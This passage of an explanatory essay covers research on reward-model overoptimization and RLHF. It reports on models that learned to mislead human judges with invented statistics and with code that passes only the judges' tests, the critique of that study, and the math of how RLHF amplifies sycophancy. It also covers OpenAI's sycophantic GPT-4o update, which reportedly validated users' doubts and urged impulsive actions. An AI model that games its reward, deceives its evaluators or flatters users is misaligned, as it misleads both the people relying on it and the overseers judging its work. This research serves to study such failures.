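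Gao and colleagues also considered whether ordinary noise could explain the fall. If a reward is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high reward partly selects for noise, so quality rises by less than the reward does, but it still rises. The fall must therefore have come from another kind of error, such as a few answers that the reward model greatly overrated.

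They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance, which is close to the case of ρ = 0. Optimizing against these reward models gained little.

The experiment can't show whether human labels tracked truth, because the gold model was trained on human labels. If OpenAI's raters favored confident falsehoods, the gold model probably did too, and a policy's gold score could rise as its answers became more confidently wrong. The curves show when a policy departs from what the gold model rewards, which may be well before or well after it departs from the truth.

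Later work has the same limitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It scored policies by how often GPT-4 preferred their answers to those in the dataset.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of comparisons to the picture. They treat optimization as choosing among normally distributed answers, much as in the calculation above, and prove that the gain in true quality can't exceed

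σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this limit. More data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data's part of the limit by only about 40%, if we ignore p. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

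The bound also holds when labels are noisy. But Aouad and colleagues model that noise with the Bradley-Terry formula, so a better answer always has more than a 50% chance of winning. Their theory therefore assumes that raters never systematically prefer the worse answer, but critics of the labels say that raters do.

### Judges who were often wrong before training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had people judge answers that language models gave before and after training, and compared those judgments with an independent standard of correctness.

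For question answering, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to pick one of two answers to a question about a long passage from QuALITY and argue for its choice. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, separately using a reward model trained on human judgments of such arguments and one trained on Arena votes. They hired 35 people to read the question, the passage and the model's argument and decide within three minutes which answer was right.

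For programming, the researchers used a version of DeepSeek-Coder and problems with an average of 34 tests each. They didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they simulated a rater. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

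The table shows the judges' overall error rate and their false positive rate, which is how often they accepted a wrong answer as right. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Reward | Error rate before RLHF | Error rate after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
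| Questions, Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before RLHF, the judges were already wrong 31% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so there was plenty of error for training to enlarge. In all three cases, the false positive rate before RLHF was more than 60% of the rate afterwards. After RLHF, the share of the models' answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed.

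The judges tried at least as hard when evaluating the model trained with RLHF. They used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Wen and colleagues also removed candidates who had been careless or inaccurate in a practice phase, and paid bonuses for correct judgments.

The error rates before RLHF don't measure how often typical comparison labels are wrong, though, because these judges assessed one answer at a time and an "unsure" response counted as a rejection. The passages also averaged about 5,000 tokens, or at least 3,500 words, which most people can't read in three minutes. The first two rows therefore show how well people judge an argument about a text they barely had time to skim.

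The trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch. Before RLHF, an argument might start by defending one choice and finish by defending the other. Afterwards, arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One judge cited an argument's made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing with it. In one pair of wrong programs, the one from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test a judge wrote. The one from after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the judge wrote.

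Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward for actual correctness. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the other rewards. So flaws in those other rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seem to have caused most of the harm. The result doesn't explain where those flaws came from.

### The missing stories

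*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), a post on the blog of ICLR, the conference that published the original paper, argues that many of the flaws were bugs. The three researchers had meant to build on the experiment and noticed that their retrained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The code never gave the reward models for question answering the story that the questions were about. Without the story, a reward model can learn which arguments sound good, but it can't check whether they fit the story. The code did give the policy the story, but cut it off so early that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The policy usually had to guess, so learning to argue more persuasively was one of the few ways it could earn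 more reward.

Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment that used general human preferences, and gave both models the full story. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

They made several changes at once, so they also ran a version with the newer model and the reasoning but without the full stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the stories produced most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the only reason it fell in the original set-up.

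Wen and colleagues said the reward model's limited information was intentional. They argued that a reward model without the text simulates a realistic rater, because human judges often can't check a long text in the time they have. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, but accepted that leading labs might be able to avoid this.

This reply is reasonable for the reward model but works less well for the policy. Raters often can't check the material they judge, but most developers would fix a setup in which the policy doesn't see the full story. The original paper's results complicate the criticism a little, because correctness improved when Wen and colleagues rewarded it directly. Even with the shortened stories, the policy could apparently learn something about which answers were right.

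The paper describes its set-up as standard practice, and Chandna and colleagues say it never mentions the missing information. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage. But it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the code gave the policy part of it, so a reader could easily have assumed the list was abbreviated.

The failed replication covers only one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know how often people would have accepted the repaired model's wrong answers. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be very convincing when it is wrong. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain that model, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the missing text explained most of the effect.

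The original study still shows what can happen when the reward is computed with little access to the truth, but it is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. The judges' error rates before RLHF are less affected, because the judges had the passage even when the reward model didn't. However, a starting model that has seen little of the story may well make unusual arguments, so the programming figure of 31.3% is probably the best guide to how often people misjudge ordinary answers of this difficulty.

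### Whether a reward model can know more than its raters

In the repaired experiment, a reward model trained on general preferences helped a policy find the right answers, even though the people who supplied those preferences had presumably never judged these stories. Perhaps the reward model could distinguish right answers from wrong ones because of what it had learned before it saw any labels. Chandna and colleagues also helped it by instructing it in the prompt to judge whether the answer was correct and by marking which quotations really came from the story.

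A reward model can be more accurate than the average label because it averages out raters' random errors. It needs another source of information to correct a mistake that most raters share. Developers usually build reward models from language models that were trained on a lot of text, including textbooks. Suppose raters reliably prefer true answers to easy history questions but can only guess at hard chemistry questions. A reward model that represents whether a statement is true could learn from the history labels to prefer true statements, and so prefer the correct chemistry answers too.

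It could also learn to prefer whatever an ordinary reader would believe. This rule fits the history labels just as well, and on chemistry it would reproduce the raters' weaknesses. If the raters had systematically preferred appealing falsehoods about chemistry instead of guessing, the labels would fit this second rule better than the first.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested how well reward models pick correct answers. They used prompts with answers that a program can check, drew 32 responses to each prompt from the same model, and formed pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. The table shows, for some of the judges they tested, how often the judge preferred the correct response. The benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), mathematics (MATH), short Python programs (MBPP-Plus) and following explicit instructions (IFEval).

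| Judge | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70% | 65% | 57% | 49% | 63% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67% | 73% | 55% | 44% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 with a judging prompt | 81% | 86% | 63% | 54% | 58% |
| Baseline using only verbosity | 48% | 50% | 48% | 31% | 52% |

The reward models did much better than chance on general knowledge and mathematics. The verbosity baseline didn't, so the reward models can't have been relying on length alone. Claude 3.5, a general chat model given instructions on how to judge, did about as well on average as the best reward model. This suggests that much of the ability to recognize correct answers comes from a model's general knowledge and not from training on comparison labels in particular, although human feedback also helped train Claude.

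On GPQA, the reward models were right 55% to 59% of the time. Skilled people from outside the field would be right about 56% of the time, if we convert their multiple-choice scores to accuracy on pairs of answers. The reward models therefore don't appear to have been much more accurate than the people a developer might hire as raters. The comparison is loose, because Frick and colleagues used pairs of worked answers and left out questions that the models writing those answers almost always or almost never got right.

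They also didn't ask people to judge the same pairs, so the results can't show that any reward model was more accurate than its labels. A direct test would collect human labels on pairs of answers whose correctness can be checked, train a reward model on some of them, and look at the remaining pairs where most raters chose the wrong answer. The reward model would have overcome the raters' shared mistakes if it scored the correct answer higher in most of those pairs, and learned them if it didn't.

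The programming results suggest that some reward models were poor measures from the start. Given two programs, InternLM2-7B-Reward chose the working one only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. Frick and colleagues found that many reward models chose worse programs as the number of candidates grew towards 32.

Frick and colleagues also used nine reward models to train versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and collected 12,190 votes from Arena's visitors on the resulting models. A reward model's ability to predict human votes was a better guide to its policy's popularity than its ability to pick correct answers. Their explanation is that correctness and human preference don't necessarily align. A developer who chose a reward model by its policy's popularity might therefore pass over one that was better at recognizing correct answers.

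These reward models are from 2024, and language models have improved a lot since then, so newer reward models may well identify correct answers that these missed. But greater capability won't help if the labels train a reward model to favor something else over truth, such as agreement with the user.

### How a mild preference for agreement becomes a habit

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia work out when this would happen. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user.

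If training finds the best trade-off between reward and drift, the new policy gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(t·r), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the reward and t is the optimization pressure, which is larger when the drift penalty is smaller. Adding up the probabilities for each kind of answer gives

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (m₁ / m₀)

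where m₁ is the average of exp(t·r) over the original policy's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its correcting ones. Sycophancy rises if m₁ is greater than m₀.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. With t = 1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.65, and the model agrees 29% of the time. With t = 10, it agrees 97% of the time. Optimization turned a mild preference in the labels into almost constant agreement without adding a new error.

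When the pressure is weak, exp(t·r) is close to 1 + t·r, so only the average rewards matter. If p is the share of answers that agreed before training, the share rises by about

t · p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

A policy that almost never agrees with false claims (p near 0) will therefore change very little at first, even if the reward favors agreement.

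To connect this to the labels, we can use the fact that a Bradley-Terry score gap is the logarithm of the odds that one answer beats the other. The average gap in reward is then the average of these log-odds over all pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction. If P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer, labeler bias leads to sycophancy under weak pressure when

average of log( P / (1 − P) ) > 0

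Raters can choose agreement more than half the time without meeting this condition. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is unusually clear. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall. But their strong preference for the clear correction outweighs their weak preference for agreement in the other cases, so the average log-odds of choosing agreement are slightly negative, and optimization would reduce sycophancy.

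Agreement can also fall under light optimization and rise under stronger optimization. Suppose all corrections score 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −1 and the other 5%, which are very charming, score 4. A model that starts by agreeing 20% of the time will agree 18% of the time at t = 0.25 and 43% at t = 1. This matches the table's prediction for labels that were fair until training went too far, even though raters preferred the charming falsehoods from the beginning.

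Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor agreement. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the belief had the higher average reward. When they applied best-of-n, sycophancy increased with n on those prompts and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

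These reward models favored the correction on most prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that human feedback simply teaches flattery. On the remaining prompts, optimization increased sycophancy. After full reinforcement learning, the policy was more sycophantic overall than the model it started from, so the increases must have outweighed the decreases.

The test used reward models, so it doesn't show that the raters behind them preferred agreement on the same prompts. The proof that labeler bias carries over to the reward model assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit to people's choices. Sharma and colleagues' results make labeler bias a plausible cause, but a real reward model might also score agreement higher because answers that agreed with the user in its training data were usually correct.

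Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because the rater then shares the user's mistakes. If they are right, thumbs-up votes from users should be especially prone to this bias.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, added that the update had validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

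OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also noted that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers.

This fits Shapira and colleagues' condition if the primary signal scored corrections higher and the votes scored agreement higher. Suppose the gap in favor of agreement is −0.4 on the primary signal and +0.6 on the votes. The combined gap is −0.2 if the votes have 20% of the weight, and +0.1 if they have half. With the same amount of optimization (t = 5) and a model that starts by agreeing with false claims 20% of the time, the first mixture reduces this rate to 8% and the second raises it to 29%.

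OpenAI hasn't published the weights or the gaps, so we can't check whether this is what happened. It called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have contributed together. Some of them, such as better use of the model's memory of past conversations, didn't change the reward.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and measures such as their votes and side-by-side preferences seemed to show that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

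The users in the test apparently approved of the policy's answers. They should have disliked them if the policy had just found odd answers that the reward model overrated, as seems to have happened when OpenAI trained InstructGPT without a drift penalty. Their approval suggests that training widened a gap that already existed between what users approve of and what is good for them, rather than that the reward model mispredicted what users would approve of.

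However, the gap was in user feedback. OpenAI didn't say what its primary signal consisted of. If that signal relied on comparison labels from trained raters, those labels had been limiting sycophancy until users' votes weakened their influence.
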